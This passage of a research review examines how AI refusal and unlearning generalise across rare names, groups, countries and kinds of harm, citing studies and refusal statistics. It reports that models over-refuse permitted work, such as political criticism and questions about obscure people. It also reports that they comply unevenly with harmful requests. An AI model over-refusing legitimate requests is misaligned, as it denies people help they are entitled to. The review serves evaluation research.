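Li and colleagues explain this with a toy model that had to store 12 features in only four dimensions. Each feature *i* has a direction *v*<sub>*i*</sub> of length one in the model's activations. The entanglement of a feature is its largest overlap with any other feature:

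*E*<sub>*i*</sub> = max |*v*<sub>*i*</sub> · *v*<sub>*j*</sub>|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

A value of 0 means the feature has its own direction, and a value of 1 means it shares its direction completely with another feature. Features with few training examples were the most entangled, and their entanglement fell sharply as the team added examples. If the same is true of language models, steering a model away from a rare concept would also disturb unrelated concepts that share its direction.

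These results are compatible with the unlearning experiments. A model that has seen a concept often may store it firmly enough that it is hard to erase and distinctly enough that it is easy to steer. But toxicity is one broad concept, and the team controlled it with steering and prompts instead of refusal training. The experiment suggests why models might handle rare concepts less reliably, though it didn't test any obscure names.

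*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes a related experiment on refusal. Two copies of the same partly trained model received a final 500 million tokens of pretraining, one on web text and the other on safety-related text, and then went through the same post-training. On all three sets of test prompts, the copy trained on safety-related text lost less of its refusal behaviour during preference training. Pretraining can therefore affect how well refusals last, but this experiment changed the subject of the text, not the frequency of a particular concept.

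### A rare name for a familiar thing

A model may also recognize a concept under its usual name but miss it under an obscure one. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) tested this with Janus-Pro, an open model that generates both text and images. They used pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for pictures a developer might want to block.

They first taught the model to draw feet when asked for "secondary balance units", an expression with fewer than ten Google results. They then trained it, using text alone, to refuse 110 requests for pictures of feet and accept 110 requests for other pictures. The requests for pictures of feet included deliberate misspellings but not the rare expression, because the imaginary developer does not know about it.

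The model refused 89% of requests that used the ordinary word and 24% of those that used the rare expression. It never refused requests for other pictures. These are averages over three training runs. In two of them, the model never refused the rare expression, so in the third it must have refused it about 72% of the time. A developer who trained the model once could have gotten either result, and would not have known to test for it.

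Aerni and colleagues attribute the failure to what they call modal aphasia, in which a model can draw something it cannot describe in words. In a separate experiment, they taught models to draw invented people from their names. The models drew the faces accurately but did little better than guessing on written questions about the same people's hair or eyes. By this account, Janus-Pro connected the rare expression with feet when it drew them, but not when it processed text, where it had learned to refuse.

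Rarity alone does not explain the result. The expression was rare on the web, but the model saw it about 300 times in the first stage of training, which went through 50 pictures of feet six times. The refusal examples also omitted the expression, so coverage differed too. A useful control would have been a common synonym that the refusal examples also omitted. If the model had missed the synonym just as often, rarity would not have been the cause.

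How a model learned an expression may matter too. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared unlearning of real faces and landmarks with unlearning of invented ones that models had learned through fine-tuning. The models forgot the invented ones much faster. An expression learned in a short round of fine-tuning may likewise be less connected to the rest of a model's knowledge than one learned in pretraining.

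### Why rarity can help or hurt

Rarity can make a safety measure more or less effective, depending on how the measure works. Suppose a model can describe a famous poison and an obscure one equally well. Unlearning would probably remove the details of the obscure poison more completely. Refusal training might work better for the famous one, because its name is more likely to appear in the safety examples. If someone got past the refusal, the information about either poison would still be in the model.

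These predictions are compatible because unlearning changes what the model can say, while refusal depends on recognizing the request. But the evidence is stronger for the one about unlearning. Krishnan and colleagues varied frequency directly and found the same pattern in real facts. The evidence that models fail to refuse requests with rare names comes from one image model and a single expression, in a test where rarity and coverage changed together.

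### Refusing because a name is unfamiliar

Rare names can also cause extra refusals, because some models decline questions about people or things they don't recognize. Brzezinka (*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, 2026) studied this with 1,200 Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, and 240 invented names. He sorted the real ones into ten equal groups by Wikipedia page views, a proxy for pretraining frequency. In the main refusal test, he asked the largest model from each of four families about a sample of 320 names and collected five answers to each question.

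Google's Gemma 4 12B was the only model that refused to answer, 44% of the time for real names and 62% of the time for invented ones. The other three (Qwen3 and two families adapted to Polish, Bielik and PLLuM) never refused in 1,600 answers each. They answered even when they had almost no relevant information. For example, Qwen3's answers were correct only 16% of the time for the best-known names.

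A smaller test of Gemma compared well-known, obscure and invented athletes, with 42 in each group:

| Athletes | Questions refused | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Well known | 24% | 14–39% |
| Real but obscure | 81% | 67–90% |
| Invented | 64% | 49–77% |

Gemma clearly refused more often when the athlete was obscure. The difference between obscure and invented athletes is less certain, since the intervals overlap. Whether the question was about a person or a city also mattered. In the main test, Gemma refused 52% to 64% of the time for real people but only 3% for cities. Brzezinka attributes this difference to a general caution about biographies.

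Even in the models that never refused, internal activations differed between real and invented names. Brzezinka trained a simple classifier on each model's activations just before it began to answer. Given one real and one invented name, the classifier scored the real one higher 86% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. The score also rose with a name's popularity, much more in the Polish-adapted models than in Gemma. Yet the Polish-adapted models always answered, while Gemma often declined. Refusal therefore depends on more than whether a model's activations distinguish unfamiliar names from familiar ones.

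Brzezinka could switch these refusals on and off in Gemma by pushing the model's activations along a direction that separated well-known athletes from obscure and invented ones. When he pushed them towards unfamiliarity, the refusal rate for well-known athletes rose from 24% to 100%. When he pushed them the other way, the rate for obscure and invented athletes fell from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent, made-up biographies. Equally strong pushes in random directions produced no refusals and garbled the text. The steering test covered one model and one kind of person, and he evaluated the direction on the same 126 athletes he had used to find it.

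*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar split among models. Models often refused when asked about little-known people and almost never when asked about universally known people, but some models never refused and wrote a confident biography of anyone.

The wording of a test can cause refusals too. According to *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding "Unknown" to the possible answers makes some models choose it when they could have answered correctly. On one dataset, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose "Unknown" for 38.6% of questions, and its accuracy fell from 76.5% to 54.1%. Testers who want to know how a model normally responds to unfamiliar names should leave this option out.

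Training can make these refusals more reliable. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) examined fine-tuning that matches the training answers to a model's existing knowledge. The evaluation included questions about plausible concepts with invented names, and one version of the method identified unanswerable questions much more consistently than the others.

All of this can distort a safety test. A model like Gemma might decline a request about an obscure toxin only because it doesn't recognize the name, which counts as incomprehension under the four labels described earlier. A model like Qwen3 might confidently make up an answer to the same request, which a judge could mistake for harmful help. Neither response would show whether the model would refuse if it knew what the toxin was.

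### Varying frequency and coverage in one experiment

None of these experiments varies frequency and coverage independently and then measures refusal. The invented biographies used by Krishnan and colleagues would suit such a test. The researchers could choose a rule that depends on what the model knows about a person, such as declining every question about anyone who worked for a particular company. They would then train the model on refusals for half of those employees and leave out the rest, dividing both the frequent and the rare people evenly:

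| | In the refusal examples | Left out of the refusal examples |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent in pretraining | Known and covered | Known but not covered |
| Rare in pretraining | Less familiar but covered | Less familiar and not covered |

The questions should not mention the employer, so that the model has to recall it. The comparison would include only employees whom the model can correctly connect to the company in a separate test. The training would also need ordinary answers about people who worked elsewhere, to keep the model from refusing questions about everyone.

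If refusal extends to everyone the model can identify as an employee, refusal rates should be similar in both columns. A sharp drop in the right-hand column at both frequencies would support the coverage view. A drop only for the rarely mentioned people who were left out would suggest that frequency affects whether a fact influences refusal, even when the model can state that fact if asked.

The smallest of the original models had 20 million parameters, so researchers could repeat the training many times and measure the run-to-run variation that complicated the image experiment. They would still have to repeat the test with a rule about harm. According to the shared-mechanism view, a model learns a general notion of harm during pretraining, but it has no reason to learn then that one company's employees are off limits.

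## Testing across people, groups and countries

If safety training works less well for rare concepts, models should protect little-known people, small groups and small countries less than prominent ones. This is hard to test because fame, political sensitivity and pretraining frequency are correlated. Xi Jinping is famous, politically sensitive and mentioned often in web text, so a model's refusal to criticize him could result from any of the three. The largest comparisons so far did not include counts of how often each name appears in a training corpus. Most of the evidence therefore shows that models treat people unevenly, but not that frequency is the cause.

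In early work on refusals, *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Reuter and Schulze (2023) trained a classifier on 10,000 Quora questions to predict whether ChatGPT would refuse a question. Words such as "trump", "indians" and "muslims" were among the strongest predictors. But they couldn't tell whether ChatGPT avoided controversial figures or whether people ask more objectionable questions about them. Their method was also unlikely to detect an effect of rare names, because the classifier can learn almost nothing from a name that occurs once or twice in 10,000 questions.

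### Criticism of political leaders

Requests to criticize a leader mainly test for over-refusal, because international human rights law protects political criticism. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compares such requests across ten places. The Board reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta funds it through an independent trust.

In March 2026, the Board asked ten models from six developers for protest flyers and satirical limericks about the authorities in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them. For each place, the Board chose four targets: a named leader, an office such as "the King", an institution, and the government as a whole. It sent every request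 five times, in English and from an Australian internet address.

On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about restrictive places and 14% of those about permissive ones. China, Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia had the highest refusal rates, according to The New Humanitarian. Taiwan came fifth, ahead of Turkey. The gap appeared only for flyers and limericks. When the Board asked for a yes-or-no opinion of a leader or government, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups.

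Some models had little or no gap. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash never refused to write a flyer or limerick, and GPT-5.2 refused about equally often for both groups (24% and 23%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% of requests about restrictive places and 16% of the others, while Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% and 1%. The two Gemini models are from the same company and probably share much of their pretraining text, so the frequency of a leader's name in that text can't by itself explain why only Gemini 3 Pro refused.

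The results for named leaders also fit poorly with an explanation based on fame. This table shows how many of five flyers each model refused to write:

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping (China) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn (Thailand) | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| King Sihamoni (Cambodia) | not reported | 5 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman (Saudi Arabia) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
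| Recep Tayyip Erdogan (Turkey) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te (Taiwan) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba (Japan) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric (Chile) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump (United States) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III (United Kingdom) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Trump and Xi are two of the most discussed people in the world, yet the three models wrote every flyer about Trump and refused 13 of the 15 about Xi. Sihamoni is far less famous than Xi, but Gemini and Llama refused every flyer about him. The refusals fit local laws on criticizing leaders better than they fit fame, though Claude usually refused to criticize Lai, whose country permits it. Claude may have learned to treat subjects connected with China as sensitive. With only ten places and five answers per leader from each model, these comparisons are suggestive at best.

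The models' stated reasons don't help much in finding the cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write one flyer about Erdogan on the grounds that it makes no such material about any political figure, but it wrote all five about Trump. The Oversight Board suggests that associations from the training text may explain some of the differences and that post-training probably explains the more consistent ones.

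The content of the training text about a subject can matter as well as the amount. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story about the Board's findings, also describes a study in *Nature* of models trained on text that governments had influenced. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT replied that it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it replied that the answer depends on the definition of democracy.

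### Taking power from people and countries

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that would shift power between people, institutions or countries. It tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on 576 requests that specify no harmful or illegal means. The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power for the user at nobody's expense, 14.5% of requests to make someone else lose power, and 23.6% of requests to take someone else's power for the user. Refusal rates rose in this order for all 24 models. The models also refused 20.3% of a control set of sensitive requests that shift no power, such as dark fiction.

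Models refused 13.8% of requests for power grabs when the target was an individual and 41.3% when it was a whole society. These requests named no real people or places, so the target's fame can't explain the increase. The team also varied the user's standing, from newcomer to dominant. Across all the power-shifting requests, models refused users of higher standing slightly more often, but the effect was not detectable in any single type of request. The team did not vary the target's standing, so the experiment can't show whether models protect the powerless better than the powerful.

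In another version, each request named the target's nationality, and the system prompt (background instructions given before the request) named the user's country. The team used the United States, China, 21 American allies, 21 Chinese allies and 21 neutral countries. Models were least likely to refuse when the target was American. Their odds of refusing were then 0.77 times the average for the five groups when the user wanted to take power from the target, and 0.70 times the average when the request would only make the target lose power.

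The United States probably appears in English web text more than any other country, so frequency evidently did not bring it extra protection. Neutral countries, many of which must appear much less often, had odds of refusal closer to the United States' than to China's. But the experiment grouped countries by alliance, not by frequency. China's allies are also poorer, less democratic and more often under sanctions than America's, so sensitivity could explain part of the difference between the two groups.

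These effects are small. When the team swapped the American and Chinese sides of a request, the overall refusal rate changed by at most 1.7 percentage points. Since changes in opposite directions can cancel out, Martorell and colleagues also calculated a score from the prompts where the swap changed the outcome:

direction = (*b* − *c*) / (*b* + *c*)

Here *b* is the number of prompts that changed from an answer to a refusal, and *c* is the number that changed from a refusal to an answer. If 12 of 200 prompts change to refusals and 4 change to answers, the refusal rate rises by only 4 percentage points, but the direction score is 0.5. The score is useful for comparing a common name with a rare one in the same request, though it is unreliable when few outcomes change.

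PowerBench also found that over-refusal varied by users' country. The odds of refusal were about 1.4 to 1.5 times as high for users from China as for users from the United States in every type of request, including the control set. Many of these requests were legitimate, so the extra refusals made the models less useful to Chinese users.

### Elections in large and small countries

Elections would be a natural place to look for a gap between large and small countries. *PowerBench* cites a study by Williams and colleagues (2025) of election disinformation in the United Kingdom. Few of the models in that study refused to write it. Those that did refused more often when the user had a right-wing persona, or when the content attacked women or Labour members of parliament. Because the study covered only one country, it can't show whether refusals depend on a country's size.

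A tester could compare the United Kingdom with a small democracy such as Malta. The harmful request might be for a message that gives voters a false polling date, and the matching harmless request for a reminder with the correct date. The tester would also check whether the model knows each country's main parties and voting rules. This check matters more here than in most tests, because a model that knows little about Maltese elections could give a voter the wrong date by mistake. The harm would be similar, but more refusal training would not fix it because the cause would be a capability gap.

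The tester would also need to know whether the developer blocks election questions with a separate filter. A filter that covers British elections but not Maltese ones would create a gap unrelated to how safety training generalizes. The Oversight Board turned off the cloud providers' filters for its test.

### Groups with dense and thin coverage

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, inserted the names of 41 groups into 800 harmful requests, such as one for a dialogue that belittles the group. They tested the older models GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Among religious groups, all three models refused requests targeting Jews or Muslims most often and those targeting Taoists least often. Among nationalities, Mexicans were always in the top three for refusals, while Americans, Canadians and the French were near the bottom.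 Gemini and Llama refused requests targeting transgender people more often than those targeting men or women, but GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

Refusals seem to follow how widely people recognize a group as a target of prejudice. That recognition is probably more closely related to how well safety training covers a group than to how often the group appears in pretraining data. The models refused relatively seldom when the target was Taoists, who might be a rare group that safety training missed, but also when it was Christians, Americans or men, who are all common in English text. Llama refused more often for Ethiopians and Congolese than for the French, who are probably mentioned more.

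Adding a second group to a phrase did not generally make refusals less likely, even though "Mexican men" is rarer than "Mexicans". When Khorramrouz and Levy combined a group that drew many refusals with one that drew few, the refusal rate usually stayed close to the first group's rate. This resembles the small drop in abstention that SELECT found for combined concepts.

All 800 requests were harmful, so the experiment can't distinguish better protection from over-refusal. A model might refuse requests about Jews because it recognizes antisemitism, or because it refuses almost anything that mentions Jews. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) included harmless requests too. The researchers asked Qwen, Ernie, DeepSeek and Hunyuan models to make positive, negative, harmful or general statements about 240 social groups in Chinese society, and collected more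 than 1.4 million answers.

Refusals varied systematically with the group, the wording and the persona the model had to imitate. Some pairings of persona and group made the answers more than 40 times as toxic as the model's default. Refusal rates for a group measured without a persona may therefore poorly predict how the model behaves with one. The experiment did not vary the groups' frequency, but a researcher could count how often the groups' names appear in a Chinese corpus and compare the counts with the refusal rates.

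Caste, the hereditary ranking of social groups in South Asia, is the main example of an identity that safety data may cover thinly. Reuter and Schulze found that many of the hostile Quora questions they read concerned caste and other Indian prejudices, and they were unsure how much these overlapped with the subjects OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to treat as harmful.

More recent models still handle caste worse than gender. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tests 11 models on questions that don't give enough information to answer, and measures how strongly their guesses favour stereotypes. When the questions only hinted at a person's group through typical characteristics, bias scores were highest for caste and lowest for gender, where several models were near zero. Open models averaged 0.60 for caste, while Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.15. Some open models also had high bias scores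 when the question named the caste, including Llama 3.1 8B at 0.48.

Instructions do not necessarily remove the bias. *Sima AIunty* (2026) asked models to judge potential marriage partners and found that their judgments differed by caste even after they were told to ignore it. For Llama, the instruction reduced the preference for partners of the same caste, but the model still rated people by how close their castes were. The paper notes that this hierarchy resembles the one in real matchmaking, so the models may have learned it from pretraining text. As in the Persian comparison, text that criticizes the prejudice may be scarce.

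Some measures of caste bias may partly measure word frequency. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) reports that DeepSeek V3 favoured dominant castes such as Brahmins and Banias and underrepresented marginalized groups such as Valmikis and Chamars. In part of its test, models fill in missing words, and they tend to choose common words over rare ones. The result could therefore reflect prejudice, word frequency, or both. *IndiCASA* (2025) offers a broader test, with sentences about caste, religion, gender, disability and socioeconomic status in India and a bias score from 0 to 100.

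All these caste tests measure biased answers, not refusals. Safety training data may contain little about caste, but that is only one possible explanation for the results. A tester could check it by counting caste names in an open safety dataset such as WildGuard's. *Sima AIunty* proposes comparing the same model before and after alignment training, and comparing models whose pretraining text contains known and different amounts of material about caste. If caste and gender bias were equally strong before alignment training and only gender bias fell afterwards, a lack of caste examples in the safety data would be a likely cause.

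### Separating frequency from sensitivity

Ignoring sensitivity can create an apparent effect of frequency or hide a real one. In a simple linear model, the measured effect is

measured effect = *b* + *c* × *d*

where *b* is the true change in the refusal rate when a name becomes ten times as common, *c* is the change for each extra point on a sensitivity scale, and *d* is how many points more sensitive names are, on average, when they are ten times as common. Suppose frequency has no effect (*b* = 0), each point of sensitivity adds eight percentage points to the refusal rate, and *d* is 0.5. The tester would measure a four-point rise that has nothing to do with frequency. If *b* were −4 points, the two effects would cancel and the tester would find nothing.

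The best remedy is to compare names that are equally sensitive but differ greatly in frequency, such as two members of one parliament who faced similar accusations. People rating how sensitive each politician is as a topic may give famous ones higher scores just because they recognize the names. To avoid this, the tester could replace the names with short descriptions of equal length.

A test could also refer to the same person in two ways. "Norodom Sihamoni" and "the King of Cambodia" are equally sensitive because they refer to the same man, but their corpus counts differ. The Oversight Board used both names and offices to reduce the influence of fame. It did not compare refusal rates for the two, but its data may already allow a small test of frequency. The tester would have to confirm that the model connects the name with the office.

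The knowledge check should also cover why a person is controversial. When the Board asked Llama 4 Maverick whether there were good reasons to protest against Ishiba, it sometimes answered no and mentioned a lack of information about why anyone would. A model with so little information could also miss a false accusation against him.

The number of names matters most here too. With 80% power at the 5% significance level, detecting a correlation *r* between log frequency and refusal rate takes about

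*n* = 3 + [2.8 / artanh(*r*)]²

names, where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. The Board's ten places would reveal only a correlation of about 0.78 or more. The 63 countries in PowerBench's three pools could reveal one of 0.35, and the 240 Chinese social groups one of 0.18. Martorell and colleagues plan to publish the verdict on every answer, so other researchers could add corpus counts without running the models again.

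Refusal selectivity can be the same for two people whom a model treats differently. In this invented example, the harmful requests ask for false criminal accusations against two equally controversial politicians, and the harmless ones ask for criticism of their voting records:

| Politician | Harmful refusal rate | False refusal rate | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 95% | 40% | 55 points |
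| Obscure | 75% | 20% | 55 points |

The model does less to prevent lies about an obscure politician than about a famous one, and it blocks too much criticism of the famous one. However, over-refusal can also affect obscure people more, as it did in Gemma's responses to questions about athletes.

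## Testing across kinds of harm

No list of harms is complete, so models will get requests for help with harms that their safety training barely covered or left out, such as the earlier example of gradually taking control of an elderly relative's affairs. On the shared-mechanism view, a model that has learned to refuse requests about violence, fraud and malware should refuse to help with this too. On the coverage view, it may not refuse until its training includes something similar.

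### The held-out-topic test

To find out which view is right, researchers can train two copies of the same pretrained model. One copy learns refusals on every topic, and the other learns from the same examples minus one topic, such as fraud. The researchers then ask both for help with fraud. The copies have the same pretraining, so any difference between their responses comes from whether safety training covered fraud, not from how often fraud appeared in the pretraining data.

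If *r* is the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests about the missing topic, the share of the training effect that carried over is

transfer = (*r*<sub>held-out</sub> − *r*<sub>untrained</sub>) / (*r*<sub>full</sub> − *r*<sub>untrained</sub>)

Suppose a model refuses 10% of fraud requests before refusal training, 90% after training on every topic, and 70% after training on everything except fraud. Transfer is 60/80, or 0.75. This score doesn't account for harmless questions about fraud, which the model may also have started to refuse. Say its false refusal rate rose from 5% to 60%, while the fully trained copy's stayed at 5%. With refusal selectivity in place of *r*, the formula gives (10 − 5) / (85 − 5), or about 0.06, so almost none of the ability to tell harmful fraud questions from harmless ones carried over.

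The result also depends on what remains in the training data. A model learns something about fraud from phishing examples, even if the researchers have removed everything labelled "fraud". If they start from a finished assistant, its developer has probably already trained it to refuse fraud, so they can't really hold the topic out.

### Refusal training on politics alone

*Safety for Whom?* reports an extreme version of this test, in which the training covered only one topic. Researchers at Multiverse Computing wanted Qwen3-8B, an open model, to refuse requests for political manipulation, propaganda and targeted persuasion but still answer factual questions about politics.

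The researchers generated the harmful prompts from a hierarchy of subtopics, aims and imaginary users. For each prompt, they instructed Qwen to refuse and used WildGuard, a classifier, to check that it had. With one attempt per prompt, 8,009 of the 40,293 prompts (19.88%) failed the check and were dropped from the dataset without notice. Both remedies described earlier helped: retrying left only 79 failures (0.20%), and attaching generic refusals restored all 40,293 prompts. The researchers don't claim that any of the repaired datasets produced a better model than the others, so it is still unclear whether the repair helps in practice.

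Training on political refusals changed the model's answers to all kinds of harmful requests. The table shows the untrained model, the version with the fewest unsafe answers, and a version that also learned from harmless examples:

| Training | Political manipulation refused | Unsafe answers, general benchmarks | False refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.47% | 26.26% | 2% |
| Political refusals only | 84.75% | 0.14% | 74% |
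| Political refusals and harmless examples | 82.8% | 18.2% | 13.2% |

The unsafe rate is an average over three public sets of harmful prompts that cover many topics. False refusals are refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts, many of which sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

The version in the middle row learned only from refusals. Its unsafe answers fell by 26 percentage points, but its false refusals rose by 72. A model can get a perfect score on harmful prompts by refusing everything, so the almost perfect scores in this row are weak evidence that safety training transfers from politics to every other kind of harm.

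The model must still have refused harmful prompts more often than XSTest's harmless ones. If it had refused 74% of all prompts regardless of their content, about 6.8% of its answers on the general benchmarks would have been unsafe (0.26 × 26.26%), and the actual figure was far lower. Perhaps it had learned to refuse anything that sounded dangerous or contentious. The training may have encouraged this, because its definition of harm was broad. One of the paper's examples of a harmful prompt is a request for an argument that Australia's border force enforced a refugee policy maliciously, which many people would consider ordinary political criticism.

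The last row better shows how much the training carried over to other harms. For this version, the researchers added 5,000 general examples and 5,000 harmless political questions. The model still refused most manipulative political requests, but it lost about 70% of the improvement on other harms. The added examples may not explain all of that loss, because this version also trained for 12 passes through the data instead of four and used the generic refusals.

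Broader training seems to work better. The paper cites results for ThinkSafe, a similar method that trained the same model on many kinds of harmful prompts. That model gave unsafe answers an average of 5.6% of the time across the three benchmarks, and its false refusal rate on XSTest was only 1.2%. The two projects may not have used identical prompts and settings, but the difference in results is large and favours the coverage view.

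Training on the harmless political questions also changed the model's behavior mostly within politics. It cut refusals of similar harmless questions from 53% to 4.6%, but false refusals on XSTest stayed at 13.2% and the unsafe rate barely changed. A second model showed the same pattern. In a separate comparison, replacing general answers from an outside dataset with Qwen's own answers reduced false refusals on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2%, so the source of the answers matters too.

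Even the smaller improvement in the last row may not be true transfer. Qwen3-8B had already been trained as an assistant and refused some harmful requests, so the political examples may only have strengthened refusals it had already learned. The experiment also covered one topic and used mostly one model.

Learning to refuse new prompts may not require a model to learn much about harm. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Llama 3 8B to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal and another to answer them with a fixed, unrelated sentence. Within about 100 training steps, both copies gave their fixed reply almost perfectly, even to harmful prompts they had not trained on. These new prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so the experiment did not test new kinds of harm, but it shows that a refusal can spread to new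 prompts as easily as an unrelated sentence can. This may be one reason Anthropic got wider transfer from training on reasons and principles.

### Guard models on unseen topics

A cleaner held-out test comes from guard models, which label prompts as safe or unsafe. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained a small guard on WildGuardMix, a public dataset that sorts unsafe prompts by topic. They then trained another version without any examples from four randomly chosen topics and tested both versions on those topics:

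| Topic | F1, topic included | F1, topic held out |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

F1 combines precision *P* (the share of flagged prompts that are really unsafe) and recall *R* (the share of unsafe prompts that the guard flags):

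F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Performance held up on three of the four topics. The drop for copyright is probably larger than it looks. The dataset labels only unsafe prompts by topic, so if each score covers only prompts labeled with that topic, there can be no false alarms and *P* is 1. The guard would then have caught 77% of copyright requests with the topic included and 45% without it.

The guard still performed well on topics that had similar categories in the remaining data. For example, another WildGuardMix category, which covers misinformation that causes material harm, stayed in the training set. Copyright has no similar category, and a request for the full text of a novel contains no alarming words. The guard may therefore have learned a fairly general notion of danger that doesn't include copyright violations. It could also miss harm in other requests that resemble ordinary ones, such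 as a request for help managing a relative's money.

Islam and Surdeanu don't report how often the version without the four topics flagged harmless prompts, so it may have flagged more prompts of every kind, just as the politics-only model refused more of every kind.

A guard also only classifies requests and relies on another part of the system to block them, whereas a chat model must both recognize the harm and decline to help. The 23-language study found that models can internally distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones without refusing the harmful ones. Good results from a guard are therefore evidence that recognition can extend to new topics, but refusal may not extend to them.

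### Uneven refusal in finished models

Outside researchers usually can't retrain a commercial model without a topic, but they can compare how it handles different kinds of harm. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts in 14 categories to 16 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. Averaged over the models, non-compliance was 95% for violent crimes, 92% for sex-related crimes and 47% for specialized advice, a category that includes medical, legal and financial advice. Individual models differed widely:

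| Category | GPT-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 100% | 100% | 92% | 85% |
| Intellectual property | 100% | 100% | 56% | 60% |
| Defamation | 83% | 92% | 17% | 42% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 89% | 50% | 75% | 67% |
| Specialized advice | 50% | 60% | 40% | 80% |

Each category had only 10 to 25 prompts, so one answer can change a model's rate by up to about ten points. The table also leaves out requests that a provider's filter blocked before the model could answer. Claude's 50% for weapons may therefore understate the share of those requests that the whole system would stop.

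Low pretraining frequency probably does not explain the low non-compliance rate on specialized advice, since web text is full of medical, legal and financial advice. A policy choice is more plausible. Many developers want their models to answer health and money questions, and a careful answer may do more good than a refusal. The categories come from Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 3, and Meta's two Llama models had the highest non-compliance rates for specialized advice (70% and 80%). With ten prompts this could be chance, but it would also be expected if each developer trains its models on its own list of harms.

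Policy and training coverage are hard to separate because developers write safety examples for the harms their policies name. For example, Llama Guard 3's elections category covers false information about voting procedures but not manipulative persuasion. A model trained on those categories might help with persuasion because Meta meant to allow it or because nobody thought of it. If a developer's published rules forbid something its model does anyway, the cause is probably a gap in training, but if the rules permit it, the low refusal rate may be intended.

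Li and colleagues used only harmful prompts, so their rates don't show whether a model with high non-compliance in a category also refuses harmless questions there.

### Chemistry as a specialist case

In chemistry, an obscure compound's name may be the only sign that a request is dangerous. Han, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *ChemSafetyBench*, tested how accurately and safely models from 2023 and 2024 handled such names. They combined about 1,700 substances with more than 500 question templates to make over 30,000 prompts for three tasks:

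| Task | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Properties | Answer yes-or-no questions about a substance's hazards | Little better than guessing |
| Uses | Answer yes-or-no questions about handling and precautions | Little better than guessing |
| Synthesis | Respond to a request to plan a single reaction | Large differences between models, with Llama 3 among the best |

The first two tasks mostly measure knowledge. A model that wrongly calls a toxic pesticide safe has a capability gap, though the mistake could still injure someone with no bad intentions. Some high scores were also misleading. The small model Vicuna scored close to GPT-4 on the yes-or-no tasks but poorly on synthesis, and the researchers suspect that its guesses happened to favour the right answer.

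Han and colleagues suggest that models do badly because technical names and descriptions of chemicals are rare in pretraining text, partly because much of this information is in databases with restricted access. They didn't count how often the names appear. In a small trial, GPT-4o answered questions about chemical properties more accurately when it could search the web, which is consistent with the model lacking knowledge. But the trial tested only factual answers, so it is weak evidence about whether rare names also weaken refusals. They suggest that Llama 3's good synthesis results have a different cause, fine-tuning specific to chemistry. If so, those results are a sign that coverage in training helps.

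Refusals in chemistry were still uneven a year later. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused 92.7% of harmful chemistry requests on one test, while most other models answered far too many. On another test, Qwen2.5 7B refused 31.1% and the larger QwQ 32B refused 33.7%.

Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026), in *onepot-Bench 0*, come closer to testing rare concepts. They asked 11 models how to make 282 compounds, 50 of them harmless and the rest hazardous, restricted or illegal. They also asked about 201 newer compounds, most of which resemble controlled drugs but are less familiar. To penalize models that refuse everything or nothing, they calculated

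index = √(*c* × *q*)

where *c* is the share of harmless requests that a model answers and *q* is the share of the other requests that it refuses, averaged over the classes of compound. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 refused almost every dangerous request but also about 95% of the harmless ones, and its index was only about 23%. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered nearly everything and scored close to zero.

The two best models were GPT-5.5, whose index fell from about 85% for the established compounds to 67% for the newer ones, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose index fell only from 84% to 80%. Because the index uses a square root, it understates the relative drop in refusals. Since *c* is the same for both groups of compounds, the ratio of the refusal rates is the square of the ratio of the indices. GPT-5.5 therefore refused about 62% as often for the newer compounds as for the established ones ((67/85)²),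 and Fable 5 about 91% as often.

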